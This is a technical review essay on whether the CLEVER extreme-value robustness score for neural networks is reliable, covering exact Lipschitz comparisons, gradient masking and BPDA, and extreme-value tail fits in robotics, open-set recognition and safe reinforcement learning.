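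How much this matters depends on p. If the steepest region fills 1% of the ball, a batch of 1,024 points will hit it with probability 0.99997, so practically every batch maximum equals L and there is nothing to extrapolate. If the region fills a billionth of the ball, all 512,000 points together will hit it with probability about 0.0005. Raising that probability to 95% would take three billion gradients, or about 170 days for one image and one rival class at the speed Weng and colleagues measured for ResNet-50.

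If the sample misses the steepest region, the fitted endpoint will be the same whether the slope there is 5 or 500. Extrapolation can help only when a network has a great many pieces and the steeper ones become rarer in a regular way. Networks need not have this structure, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) constructs a staircase function whose steep parts are narrow enough for the sample to miss.

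### Where the random points fall

The earlier CIFAR-10 calculation showed that uniform samples almost never fall close to the image, the region that matters most to an attacker. The share of the ball's volume within a fraction r of its radius is r^d. The table applies this formula to all three datasets, for 512,000 points in a Euclidean ball of radius 5.

| Dataset | Inputs | Share of the ball within 99% of its radius | Typical distance of the closest point |
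|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4 in 10⁴ | 4.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4 in 10¹⁴ | 4.98 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1 in 10⁶⁵⁷ | 4.9996 |

The points are also in unhelpful directions. A random displacement of length 5 in 3,072 dimensions has a component of only about 5/√3072, or 0.09, along any direction chosen in advance, such as the direction of a successful attack. In effect, the procedure adds random noise to every pixel and measures the slope at the noisy image, whereas an attack moves the image a short distance in a carefully chosen direction.

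The stated settings are even stranger for the maximum norm. The paper gives R = 5 for all its experiments, but 1 as the largest possible change to a pixel. Unless the software moved the points back into the valid range, almost all of the maximum-norm gradients came from inputs that are not images.

None of this proves that a particular score is wrong. The fitted endpoint could be about right if slopes at a distance of 5 resemble those near the image. But we can't tell whether they do from this sample or a larger one from the same ball.

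### Comparisons with exact constants

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, computed the steepest slope exactly for some small networks. Their method, LipMIP, uses the fact that the gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which units are on and which are off. It represents each unit's state by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Linear inequalities describe both the network's calculation and the backpropagation of its gradient. A mixed-integer programming solver then searches for the largest gradient norm and can rule out many on-off patterns at once. Solving time grows exponentially in the worst case. The method covers perturbations in the maximum norm and the 1-norm, but not the Euclidean norm.

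For CLEVER they used the full 512,000 gradients and the default fitting parameters from Weng and colleagues' released code. They also recorded the largest of just 1,000 sampled gradient norms, with no fit, and several guaranteed upper bounds. The MNIST networks have 60 hidden units and distinguish 1s from 7s. The regions are balls around random points, not real digits. The table gives the average errors in L.

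| Region | Largest of 1,000 gradients | CLEVER | Tightest guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum norm, radius 0.1 | −42% | −37% | +39% |
| MNIST, 1-norm, radius 0.1 | −44% | −38% | +43% |
| MNIST, 1-norm, radius 0.2 | −35% | −27% | +33% |
| Untrained networks, 16 inputs, unit cube | −30% | −13% | +168% |
| Synthetic data, 10 inputs, unit cube | −33% | +28% | +39% |

On the MNIST networks the fitted endpoint was far too low. An estimate of L that is 37% too low makes the score about 59% too high. These errors occurred in balls much smaller than the one in the original experiments, so a small radius does not guarantee an accurate estimate. CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as the plain maximum and also fitted a distribution, yet it reduced the shortfall by only five to eight percentage points. Part of that reduction must come from the additional gradients, so extreme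 value theory contributed less than the full five to eight points.

With ten inputs and synthetic data, CLEVER made the opposite error and overestimated the steepest slope. The 512,000 sampled points may cover ten dimensions well enough to come close to the true maximum, and the fit then extrapolates past it. An overestimate makes the score too low, which is the safe direction. In another experiment on synthetic data, the published table lists no error for CLEVER and an error of 4.18% for LipMIP. Since LipMIP is the reference, the two rows were probably swapped, which would make CLEVER's error about +4%.

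For anyone who needs a safe answer, the comparison with guaranteed bounds matters more. In the first row of the table, CLEVER took 21 seconds on average and the exact calculation took 69. The bound with an error of +39% took 0.2 seconds. It lets the variables in LipMIP take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a much easier linear program. Fast-Lip, published a few months after CLEVER by several of the same researchers, took 0.002 seconds and was 63% too high. On these networks, then, a guaranteed bound was about as accurate as CLEVER, much faster, and wrong in the safe direction. On the synthetic data, where the region is the whole unit cube, these two bounds were 362% and 388% too high. The tightest bound there came from LipSDP, which took 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.8 for CLEVER.

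CLEVER did much better in another comparison. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) checked it against a method with guaranteed error limits and found an average relative error of about −1%. Some of the networks in that paper fit curves to data and have very few inputs, so random points can cover the region well. This may explain most of the difference from the MNIST results.

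Even there, one estimate was badly wrong. During the training of a ReLU network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127 after the 251st pass through the data, but below 4 after every other pass. The guaranteed method confirmed that the value of 127 was false. The fit may have put the tail index close to zero, which also puts the endpoint very far away. The resulting score would be about thirty times too small, and a user with only the CLEVER estimate could not tell whether the network or the fit had changed.

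Exact values can now be computed for the Euclidean norm too, where CLEVER had most of its known violations. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) splits the input region according to whether individual ReLU units are on or off, computes an upper bound on the slope in each part, and keeps splitting the part with the highest bound. Once that part is a single linear piece, its slope is the exact maximum. For a network with 10 inputs and 90 hidden units, the method produced a first bound of 139.8 after 0.2 seconds and the exact maximum slope, 19.5, after 79 seconds. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. *LipBaB* classifies CLEVER as a heuristic but does not compare CLEVER's estimates with its own exact values.

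All these networks are tiny next to an ImageNet classifier, for which nobody has an exact constant to compare with. It would be rash to assume that the estimates improve with size. Jordan and Dimakis's proof that L is hard even to approximate shows that, for perturbations in the 1-norm and the maximum norm, the factor by which an efficient deterministic algorithm may be wrong grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Trained networks may be much easier than the worst case, but this would have to be measured.

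The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues describes extreme value methods as scalable and often tight in practice but without formal certificates. It says LipSDP and LipMIP give much stronger guarantees but require more computation. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) makes the same assessment in nearly the same words, so the two amount to a single opinion. The lack of formal certificates is beyond dispute, but "often tight" fits the networks with few inputs better than the MNIST networks, where the estimates of L were 27% to 38% too low.

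Software documentation can obscure this distinction. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an open-source library that includes the score. It introduces the score as an estimate but then defines it as a distance within which the classification cannot change. That definition holds only for the true L, so a user who needs a guarantee has to get an upper bound on L from another method.

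## Can gradient masking fool the score?

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative while leaving the model vulnerable. Most attacks follow gradients, so a masked network can defeat them and look robust when it isn't. Computing the CLEVER score doesn't require an attack, but it depends on gradients just as heavily. In April 2018 Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that masking therefore makes the score unreliable too.

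### The staircase

The argument needs only a fragile network and a rounding step. Let g be the fragile network's logit gap, and let h be a staircase function that rounds every input value up to the next multiple of 1/c:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

The masked network rounds its input and then proceeds as before, so its logit gap is f(x) = g(h(x)). Goodfellow then reasons as follows.

1. The staircase is flat between its edges, so the gradient of f is zero everywhere except at the edges.
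2. The edges take up no volume, so random points miss them with probability 1 and every sampled gradient is zero.
3. The CLEVER calculation therefore treats f as a constant function, which no perturbation could change.
4. Rounding barely moves the image, so the masked network is still about as fragile as the original.

When the estimated slope is zero, the score equals its cap, R = 5. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network and random rival classes, successful attacks had an average size of 0.37, so a staircase would raise the score to about 13 times that size. The fourth premise is easy to check for c = 255, because ordinary image files store each color value as a multiple of 1/255 and the staircase does not change these values. Any adversarial image saved in an ordinary file therefore has the same effect on both networks.

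Because f jumps at every edge, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the margin theorem does not apply to it. Goodfellow raises this objection himself and answers it by replacing each jump with a steep ramp that fills a small fraction δ of the step. The slope of the staircase is then 1/δ on the ramps and zero elsewhere, which makes f Lipschitz continuous whenever g is. Its true constant L is about 1/δ times that of the original network. As δ shrinks, L grows without limit and the guaranteed margin g(x₀)/L goes to zero. The chance of sampling a ramp also goes to zero, so the score goes to 5.

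### How narrow the ramps must be

The ramps must be far narrower than those in Goodfellow's illustration, which are a fifth as wide as a step (δ = 1/5). Goodfellow notes that a random point then has zero derivative with probability 1 − δ. That is correct for one input value, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random point has about 600 of them on ramps at once. The gradient there is typically about √5 times as steep as the original network's, so the score falls.

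Narrowing the ramps at first lowers the score further. When δ is one in a million, most sampled points miss every ramp, but the 512,000 points together land on ramps about 1,600 times, and each hit multiplies the slope in that pixel by a million. These steep slopes raise the fitted endpoint, so the score is almost zero.

The ramps can fool the score only if no sampled input value lands on one. The sample contains 512,000 × 3,072, or about 1.6 billion, input values, and their positions within a step are close to uniform. If a ramp fills one part in 1.6 billion of each step, one value will land on a ramp on average, and there is a 37% chance that none will. For a 95% chance that none will, the ramp must fill about one part in 31 billion.

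The usual 32-bit number format is too coarse to represent such ramps. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains that a 32-bit number has 23 bits for its fractional part, which puts neighboring numbers near 0.5 about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A ramp that fills one part in 1.6 billion of a step is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹² wide, about 24,000 times narrower than that gap. Hardly any ramp would contain a 32-bit number, so in practice the smoothed function is still the staircase. If ramps were typically wide enough to contain even one 32-bit number near 0.5, they would be hit about 24,000 times.

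Moving a staircase with the same steps deeper into the network doesn't help. Even if only one number passed through the staircase, the ramp could fill no more than about 1/512,000 of a step, a width of 8 × 10⁻⁹, which is still too narrow near 0.5. The construction would work in 64-bit arithmetic, where a ramp 2.5 × 10⁻¹² wide contains about 22,000 representable numbers.

The smoothed version is still a valid mathematical counterexample. For networks run in practice, however, the case against the score depends on the unsmoothed staircase and on how computer arithmetic affects gradients.

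### Rounding inside the computer

Goodfellow also argues that the theorem's conditions can never hold on a digital computer. A computer stores each number in finitely many bits, so any function it calculates either stays constant or changes in jumps.

This argument is too broad, because backpropagation applies the derivative formula of the ideal function rather than measuring the slope of the rounded output. For x² at x = 0.5, it evaluates 2x and gets 1, however coarsely the program rounds x² itself. The explicit staircase is different because its own formula has a derivative of zero.

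The argument is stronger when limited to gradients that become zero through rounding. A sigmoid unit computes s = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), whose derivative is s(1 − s). At u = 18, s is only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ below 1, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 and the computed derivative is exactly 0. Goodfellow points out that this kind of saturation had already interfered with attack-based tests of a defense in 2017.

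More recent work on verification, which tries to prove properties of networks, has confirmed that a network's mathematical function and the program that runs it can differ in important ways. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), an attacker can even build a network that misbehaves only on certain hardware or software, because the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would miss these differences, so the problem affects exact methods as well as sampling.

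The last criticism is that a user who gets a good score cannot tell a robust network from a masked one. For the pure staircase, the software is more at fault than the method, since a program could easily check for half a million gradients of exactly zero and a score of exactly 5 for every image. Partial masking is harder to notice. A mask that cuts every gradient to a third of its size triples the score but leaves the shape of the fitted distribution unchanged. On MNIST, the fit gave no sign that the bounded-ReLU network's scores were too high.

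### The reply of October 2018

In the paper that introduced the second-order score, Weng and colleagues replied that the concerns "can be safely eliminated" and offered three remedies.

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities and can saturate. CLEVER uses the raw scores, so saturation in the softmax cannot affect it, but saturated units in earlier layers still can.

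The second is to sample widely. Some defenses flatten the network only in a small region around each image, so most of the random points fall outside it. Wide sampling works against these local masks but not against a staircase function, which is flat everywhere except at its jumps.

The third remedy deals with the staircase directly. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had developed to attack masked networks. The program applies the rounding step h as usual when it computes the output. When it computes the gradient, it treats h as the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged:

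∇f(x) ≈ ∇g evaluated at h(x).

For g(x) = x² and x = 0.5, a staircase with c = 255 rounds x up to 0.502, and BPDA gives a slope of 1.004 instead of 0. The approximation is reasonable as long as h(x) stays close to x.

Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet, an ImageNet classifier, with two transformations that mask gradients. The first, bit-depth reduction, keeps only the top three of the eight bits in each color value, which makes it a step function with eight levels. The second is JPEG compression, the usual method for shrinking photograph files, set to 75% quality. They scored 100 randomly chosen images, excluding any that the network misclassified, using 200 batches of 1,024 points each. The table gives average Euclidean scores.

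| | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Bit-depth reduction, with BPDA | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression, with BPDA | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28%, and the paper concludes that the transformations add no real robustness. But a large increase was unlikely anyway, because BPDA removes the transformation from the gradient. The paper does not explain why the scores fell. The degraded images may have smaller logit gaps, or the gradients at the rounded points may be steeper. The paper reports no scores without BPDA, which would have shown how much the masking distorts them, and it gives only one set of attack sizes for all three versions of the network.

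With BPDA, the score measures the robustness of the network behind the rounding step. The full network that users run, including that step, may be more fragile. For example, bit-depth reduction rounds a color value of 63 down to 32 but leaves 64 unchanged. Raising a pixel from 63 to 64, which nobody would notice, therefore changes the inner network's input at that pixel by 32 levels. An attacker can look for pixels near such a threshold, and even the exact Lipschitz constant of the inner network would not rule out this attack.

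The identity is also the wrong substitute for some layers. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes input transformations designed to defeat BPDA by keeping h(x) from being close to x. The general form of BPDA allows any differentiable function that resembles the masking layer, but the evaluator must know the layer is there and construct the substitute.

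The reply also claims that the objection concerns a different setting, in which an attacker who cannot see the network's internals estimates gradients by finite differences, comparing outputs at nearby inputs. This misreads the objection. Goodfellow never discusses finite differences, and black-box attacks appear only in the title of a paper he cites. His staircase makes the ordinary gradient zero, and the reply itself says that automatic differentiation cannot handle such a layer.

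Finite differences can help expose a staircase. If an evaluator compares g(h(x)) at two points 0.04 apart in one input value, the interval covers about ten steps of width 1/255, and the change in output divided by the change in input is close to the slope of the original network. *DRIFT* (2025) runs a similar check on its own defense, comparing backpropagated slopes with finite differences along ten random directions per image. The mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01. If these are absolute differences, they are not very reassuring, because they are similar in size to the slopes being checked. The median gradient norm was 1.67, so for an image with 150,528 values, the slope in a random direction would typically be only about 0.004.

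The two sides are closer on the main point than they appear. Goodfellow had already conceded that the score might be reasonable if its user knew what was destroying the gradients and could remove it, for example by taking out the staircase. BPDA is a practical way to do that. It doesn't answer the objection that the score can fail silently, because the user still has to know about the mask.

### Masks that nobody has declared

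Masking is often unintentional. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on it. They defeated six of these completely and one partially. Their paper also lists warning signs of masking. It is suspicious if an attack that takes many small steps does no better than a single-step attack, if an attack with access to gradients does no better than one without, if an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.

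Masking can also arise without any defense. Mahmood and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of the standard attack on all 1,000 test images, and the network kept 100% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel completely, which is impossible for a real classifier. In a worked example from this type of network, the raw scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax probability of the wrong class is then about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the program rounded to zero, so the gradient of the usual loss was also zero. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss based on the difference between the raw scores, the ResNet-20's accuracy under the same unlimited attack fell to zero. CLEVER also uses that difference, so this case supports the first remedy in the reply.

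Gradient masking can also come from training, in which case there is no layer for BPDA to replace. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compares CIFAR-10 networks by the cosine of the angle between the perturbations from a one-step and a many-step attack. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, so it measures how well the initial gradient predicts the direction of a longer attack. The table shows three of the networks, attacked with changes of up to 8/255 per color value.

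| Training | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, many-step attack | Cosine | Gradient norm of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 43% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| On one-step attacks of size 16/255 | 77% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| On many-step attacks of size 8/255 | 35% | 29.5% | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The second network learned to resist one-step attacks by making its gradients misleading. The cosine clearly separates it from the third network, which is partly robust, but not from the first, which has no defense. Gomes also warns that the values depend on the architecture, so each kind of network needs its own robust example for comparison.

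CLEVER uses the size of the gradient and ignores its direction, so the last column is the relevant one. The masked network had the largest gradients of the three. These are gradients of the loss, not of the logit gap, but they suggest that this kind of mask need not inflate the score. CLEVER is vulnerable instead to masks that make gradients small.

Automatic checks can catch the extreme cases. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six warning flags for attacks, the first of which is triggered when an input gradient has zero norm or its computation fails. Applied to CLEVER's samples, it would flag the staircase but miss a gradient that is three times too small. Pintor and colleagues stress that the absence of a flag does not prove robustness, just as passing a software test does not prove that a program has no bugs.

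A more demanding approach is to plant a known weakness and see whether the evaluation finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) replaces only the last layer of a network. It trains the new layer to distinguish random points inside a ball of radius ε around an image from random points on the ball's surface. If the layer separates the two groups perfectly, every sampled surface point is an adversarial example at distance ε. An attack that finds no adversarial example is then too weak to support any claim about the original network. The published evaluations of 11 out of 13 defenses failed this test.

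Such tests remain useful because developers still overlook masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) applied the planted-weakness test to a new defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, and the original evaluation found the weakness only 60% of the time. Their stronger attack cut the defense's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a compression-based defense did about as well with random noise as with the supposed gradient, which indicates masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that there is still no general procedure that covers deterministic and randomized models, models that handle several kinds of input, and AI agents.

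The planted weakness could also test CLEVER. The altered network's margin is at most ε by construction, so any score above ε is wrong. A staircase in one of the retained layers would still produce a score of 5, which would fail this test for any ε below 5, even if the evaluator didn't know about the staircase. A score below ε would be weaker evidence, for the same reason that a score below the size of a successful attack is.

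## What other quantities in networks have been fitted with extreme value tails?

Researchers have fitted extreme value tails to a classifier's gradient norms (to compute the CLEVER score), the errors of a learned robot model, the distances between a network's internal representations of its inputs, and the losses of a trained agent. A bad fit undermines a safety guarantee in some of these uses but does little harm in others.

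### Planning with a learned model of a robot

A robot's planner needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the control signal. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues train a network g for this purpose and bound its distance from the true next state f. They can measure the error f − g at the training points, and between those points it can grow no faster than its Lipschitz constant L allows. Let e be the largest error at any training point, and b the greatest distance from any point of a chosen region to the nearest training point. The error anywhere in the region is then at most

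ε = Lb + e.

In their one-dimensional illustration, e is 0.116, b is 0.363 and L is 0.192, so ε is 0.186.

The planner considers only paths inside the region and keeps them at least ε away from obstacles. At every step the robot chooses the control that would, according to g, return it to the planned path, so the errors do not accumulate. This correction requires at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm under velocity control meets that condition, but a car does not.

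They estimate L with Wood and Zhang's pairwise method and add 1.96 standard errors to the fitted endpoint, so the estimate should be high enough with probability 97.5%. The correction step depends on two more Lipschitz constants, which they estimate the same way. The stated probability of safety is therefore 0.975³, or about 93%.

The 93% applies to the three estimates together, not to individual journeys. If all three are high enough, every plan in the region is safe for all time, but if one is too low, every plan relies on the same faulty bound. The figure assumes that the robot's behavior is deterministic, that the samples are independent, and that the maxima follow the reverse Weibull law, which the theorem guarantees only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The standard error measures how much the fit would vary under that law, so it doesn't account for a steep region that the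 sample missed. The added margins raised the estimates of L by only 0.6% to 6.4%, far less than CLEVER's shortfall on the small MNIST networks. In the illustration above, a true L of 0.3 would raise ε to 0.225.

Some of the samples were also small. For one model of a seven-jointed arm, L was estimated over 14 input variables from only 275 points. These points form 137 separate pairs, each giving one slope, and each maximum is taken over many slopes, so the sample yields few maxima. Using each point in several pairs gives more slopes, but those slopes are not independent.

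All the fits passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but that test does not check the endpoint, so the simulated runs are better evidence. In 20 plans that moved the arm around a table, the largest deviation from the planned path was 0.107, just inside the bound of 0.111, and the arm never hit anything. For a simulated quadrotor, the deviations stayed below a tenth of the bound. A planner that used the same kind of learned model but ignored the trusted region drove the arm into the table. These runs support ε for the paths tried, but they cannot confirm L, because the robot may never have visited the places where the error changes fastest.

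### Distances from familiar inputs

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, even if the input shows something absent from its training data. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) propose a final layer called OpenMax that can reject such inputs. For each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, they average the raw score vectors of the correctly classified training images and measure each image's distance from this average. They fit a Weibull distribution to each class's 20 largest distances.

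For a new image, the fitted distribution function converts the distance from a class's average into a number between 0 and 1. OpenMax uses these numbers to reduce the scores of the ten highest-scoring classes, by up to 90% for the top one, and adds the amount removed to the score of an extra class, "unknown". (The printed formula has the Weibull term reversed, so it would penalize typical images instead.) The network rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low.

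Bendale and Boult tested this on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the known classes, 15,000 from other categories, and 15,000 artificial patterns that fool networks into confident answers. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a threshold on the softmax probability, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. They left out adversarial images and expected OpenMax to miss those aimed at a similar class, such as one species of shark altered to pass for another. They chose the tail size of 20 by tuning. Larger tails rejected more unknown images but also more known ones.

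Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, fit a separate Weibull distribution for each training point. They fit it to the point's smallest margins, where a margin is half the distance to a point of another class. Their Margin Distribution Theorem states that if the smallest margin has a continuous, non-degenerate limit law, that law is Weibull. The proof negates the margins, which turns minima into maxima and leaves the three extreme value laws as candidates. It then rules out all but the reverse Weibull law because a negated margin cannot exceed zero. This step is invalid as it stands, because bounded quantities can also belong to the Gumbel domain of attraction.

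The fit gives the probability that a new point x′ lies within the margin of x:

Ψ = exp{−(‖x − x′‖/λ)^κ},

where λ and κ are the fitted scale and shape. The classifier chooses the class of the training point with the highest Ψ, and rejects x′ if even that value is below a threshold.

Rudd and colleagues concede that the theory offers no way to choose how many margins to fit. On a dataset of letters, they used 75, or 0.5% of the training data. On ImageNet, tuning selected 33,998, about half of the first batch of training points. The classifier still did much better on ImageNet than an earlier method based on class averages, but a limit theorem for extremes provides little justification for fitting half of the data.

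*Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (Vignotto and Engelke, 2018) raises further objections. The fit assumes that the smallest possible margin is zero, which is false when a gap separates the classes. It also applies the law for maxima to many extremes from a single sample, which calls for the generalized Pareto law instead. The main objection is that distances between known classes carry no information about unknown ones. A known class that is far from the others gets wide margins, and an unknown class nearby can fall within them.

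They demonstrate this with three simulated known classes and a well-separated unknown one. They measure success by the AUC, the probability that a method rates a random point from the unknown class as less familiar than a random point from a known class. The Extreme Value Machine scored 0.853, while their two methods scored 0.997 and 0.999.

One of these methods uses the tail index itself to test whether a new point resembles the training data. If the data have p features and the new point lies where the training data have positive density, the chance that a training point falls within a small distance r of it is proportional to r^p, so the negated distances have tail index −1/p. For a point outside the data, the same estimator tends to zero. Its test datasets had at most 21 features, while the ImageNet test of the Extreme Value Machine had 4,096. In that many dimensions, a point rarely has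 neighbors close enough for the r^p relation to hold.

These methods are now mainly of historical interest. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary classifier more carefully and rejected inputs whose highest raw score was low. They beat the best published results on four of six standard benchmarks without fitting any tail.

### An abstaining classifier with a guarantee

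*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) also fits distances, using a method called SPADE ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar). SPADE represents each image in the network's latent space by the activations h(x) of an internal layer. For every class, it measures how far each training image is from its k-th nearest neighbor in the class, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the distances above a threshold. The classifier abstains if a new image is further from the training images of its predicted class than q, a high quantile of the fitted distribution.

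The guarantee concerns an attacker who alters a training image by an amount ε so that the network assigns it to another class. Suppose that h has Lipschitz constant K, and that the original image is at least m away from the relevant training image of the wrong class. The alteration moves the image by at most Kε in latent space. If the classifier does not abstain, the altered image ends up within q of that training image. Therefore m ≤ Kε + q, which gives

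ε ≥ (m − q)/K.

With m = 0.6, q = 0.4 and K = 10, any attack that escapes rejection must have a size of at least 0.02.

Using this bound requires a valid upper bound on K, which is hard to obtain for a large network. Atienza and colleagues report that their bound is positive in practice, but its sign doesn't depend on K.

The choice of m is a more serious problem. Their formula defines m as the distance that a random pair of images from the two classes exceeds with probability 1 − τ, but an attacker doesn't choose a target at random. If τ is 5% and the wrong class has 5,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, then on average 250 of them are closer than m to the image being attacked, and the attacker needs only one of them. The bound would have to use the smallest distance between the classes, which is the lower endpoint of the distance distribution.

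With a classifier trained on ImageNet, the plain distance to the nearest neighbors had a slightly higher AUC than SPADE on four of five collections of unfamiliar images. The fitted tail was more useful when only a small fraction of the training images was available, because SPADE's accuracy held up while the plain distance's fell. Against adversarial images on CIFAR-10, SPADE's average AUC was 86.1%, compared with 85.8% for the plain distance. When set to catch 95% of the adversarial images, SPADE also rejects 54% of the ordinary ones. The adversarial images came from a one-step attack, and networks that resist one-step attacks can fail completely against longer ones.

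### Rare large losses in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. When some actions are dangerous, designers often assign them a cost and limit the average total cost across runs. An average of 20 satisfies a limit of 25 even if many runs exceed 25.

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present EVO, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a generalized Pareto distribution during training to the amounts by which total costs exceed their average. EVO then requires the average plus a chosen quantile of the fitted excess to stay within the cost limit.

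The average is a very low threshold, since about half of all runs exceed it when costs are roughly symmetric. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ little from normal ones. They report good results from fits to only 20 values, and to only 10 on one task. With 20 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.22, which is too large to distinguish a bounded tail from a heavy one.

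To enlarge the sample, EVO reuses costs from earlier policies, multiplying each by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This weighting can recover an average but distorts quantiles. For example, if every run had a cost of exactly 10, the multiplied costs would still spread out around 10.

In simulated navigation and movement tasks, EVO brought the cost below the limit of 25 and kept it there, while a standard method that constrains the average exceeded the limit in one navigation task. But the published curves show average costs, and the theorem behind the claim of "zero violation" also concerns the expected cost, so neither shows how often single runs exceed the limit. When Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted quantile with a constant, the policy still met the limit but earned less reward. The fit may therefore help mainly by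 setting a safety margin of reasonable size.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, minimize the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 99.9% level, which is the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. In a sample of 50,000 losses, only 50 determine it directly. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution above a lower threshold u and calculate

CVaR = u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

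where s is the probability of exceeding u divided by 0.001. The formula requires ξ < 1, because the average is infinite for heavier tails. With σ = 1 and 1% of losses above u, the CVaR is 2.4, 3.3 or 4.9 above the threshold for ξ = −0.2, 0 or 0.2. An error in ξ therefore affects the CVaR more than the quantile, which ranges only from 1.8 to 2.9.

Davar and colleagues' earlier version of the method, from 2025, had to recalculate the objective for every parameter of the policy. Pérez Mendoza and Godin compute all the derivatives at once by automatic differentiation, which makes the method practical for neural networks. They choose the threshold u with a sequence of goodness-of-fit tests and use the plain average of the worst losses if no threshold passes. They estimate the shape parameter ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses as ½(1 − mean²/variance). This estimate is always below ½,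 so it will be too low whenever the true ξ is above ½.

They tested it on a network that trades a stock to offset the losses from selling an option, using simulated stock prices that occasionally jump. They trained one policy with the tail fit and another on the plain average of the worst losses. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, both policies had a mean error of −1.31 and similar 95th percentiles. On 3,000 paths selected from the 0.1% with the highest option payoffs, the tail fit reduced the mean error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest error from 114 to 84.

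Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not reduce overall risk by the same amount. In a separate comparison, the two objectives led to similar CVaR on validation data after about 20 rounds of training, although the tail fit reached that level faster and more consistently. The tail fit did better on the extreme paths with both 50,000 and 400,000 training paths, so a shortage of data may not fully explain its advantage. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) instead train networks to make the tail easier to forecast.

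### Endpoints, quantiles and rankings

Like the CLEVER score, the robot planner needs an estimate of the endpoint, and if that estimate is too low, the bound can be invalid for the whole region.

EVO and SPADE's abstention rule use quantiles, and the hedging policy uses the average of the values beyond a quantile. An error in these estimates changes how often runs exceed a limit. For example, one run in 300 might exceed a limit that only one in 1,000 should.

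OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine need little more than a ranking of inputs by familiarity, because their users can tune the rejection threshold on other data. Using one fitted curve to convert all distances into probabilities preserves their order, and therefore the AUC, even if the probabilities are badly wrong. Fitting a separate curve for each class or training point can change the order, but a good AUC still doesn't show that an input with a fitted probability of 0.999 is a one-in-a-thousand event.

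## How can a failure be forecast from a test in which it never occurred?

To forecast a language model's rare failures, a tester needs roughly correct probabilities, not just a ranking of queries. A yes-or-no test provides little information about those probabilities. If each of 1,000 queries gets one answer and none is harmful, the tester can be 95% confident only that the average failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which still allows about three million harmful answers to a billion queries. Fitting a tail to these results can't improve the estimate, because the fit relies on differences among the most extreme values, and all 1,000 values are zero.

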